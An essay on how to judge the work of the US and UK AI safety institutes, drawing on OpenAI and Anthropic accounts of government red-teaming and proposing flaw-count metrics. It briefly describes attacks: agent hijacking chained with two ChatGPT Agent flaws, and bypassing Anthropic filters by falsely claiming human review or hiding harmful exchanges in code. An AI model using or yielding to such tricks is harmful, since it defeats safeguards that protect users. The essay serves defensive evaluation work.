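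A government could learn almost nothing about whether its institute had worked from ten years without a catastrophe. It would have to wait centuries or compare a great many countries. That is a good reason not to demand a trial, but governments should still estimate what their institute would have to achieve and keep count of what it does achieve.

The most useful public evidence so far comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each published an account on 12 September 2025 of how the British and American institutes had tested their safeguards.

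OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Together they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

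CAISI's discovery of flaws in an OpenAI product is good evidence that an institute can find something the developer has missed. It is weaker evidence of harm prevented, because the product was already on the market and OpenAI did not report that anyone else had found the flaws. The work also had little to do with adversary models or foreign competition. Finding dangerous flaws in American products was the job CAISI's predecessor had been set up to do.

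UK AISI started earlier in the process, attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three months before GPT-5. The institute would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, and others to better training for the systems that screen conversations.

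By the end, UK AISI could still find attacks that got past all of the safeguards, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. This result is close to a before-and-after measurement, though OpenAI gave no figures for how much harder the attacks had become. The testers also had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have, such as being able to read the monitoring system's reasoning and working with account bans turned off. Some of the flaws they found might therefore never have been useful to anyone else.

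Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Government testers got past an early version of the company's filters by falsely stating that a person had already reviewed the material. Another attack, which hid harmful exchanges in code, led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards rather than just fix the flaw. The institutes tested several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards.

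Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, and outsiders know about the fixes of 2025 mainly because the companies chose to describe them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the tests that the two institutes have published. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, with industry fees paying for the work.

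UK AISI's own figures are less informative than the companies' stories. Beaumont cited more than 30 models tested, dozens of weaknesses found in work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with Gray Swan. According to Raconteur, the institute's testing of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, which would mean that about 3% of attempts succeeded. Many of the successful attempts were presumably variations on the same trick, and the total doesn't show how many weaknesses anyone fixed. Raconteur also noted that the institute had published only two detailed evaluations.

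An institute could publish more useful numbers without giving attackers any help:

- how many serious flaws it found that the developer had missed
- how many of them the developer fixed before release
- how many hours a skilled team needed to break the safeguards before the fixes, and how many afterwards
- whether the fixes still worked when a new team attacked them months later

It could even estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. If a developer finds a flaws, the institute independently finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is:

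a × b ÷ c

Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws, the institute finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 12 ÷ 8 = 30. Together they have found 24, including four that the developer missed, so about six remain undiscovered. If the institute had found only flaws the developer already knew about, it would have added nothing, however long its list was.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the number left is probably higher than six. The two teams would also have to work separately at first, whereas UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week in 2025.
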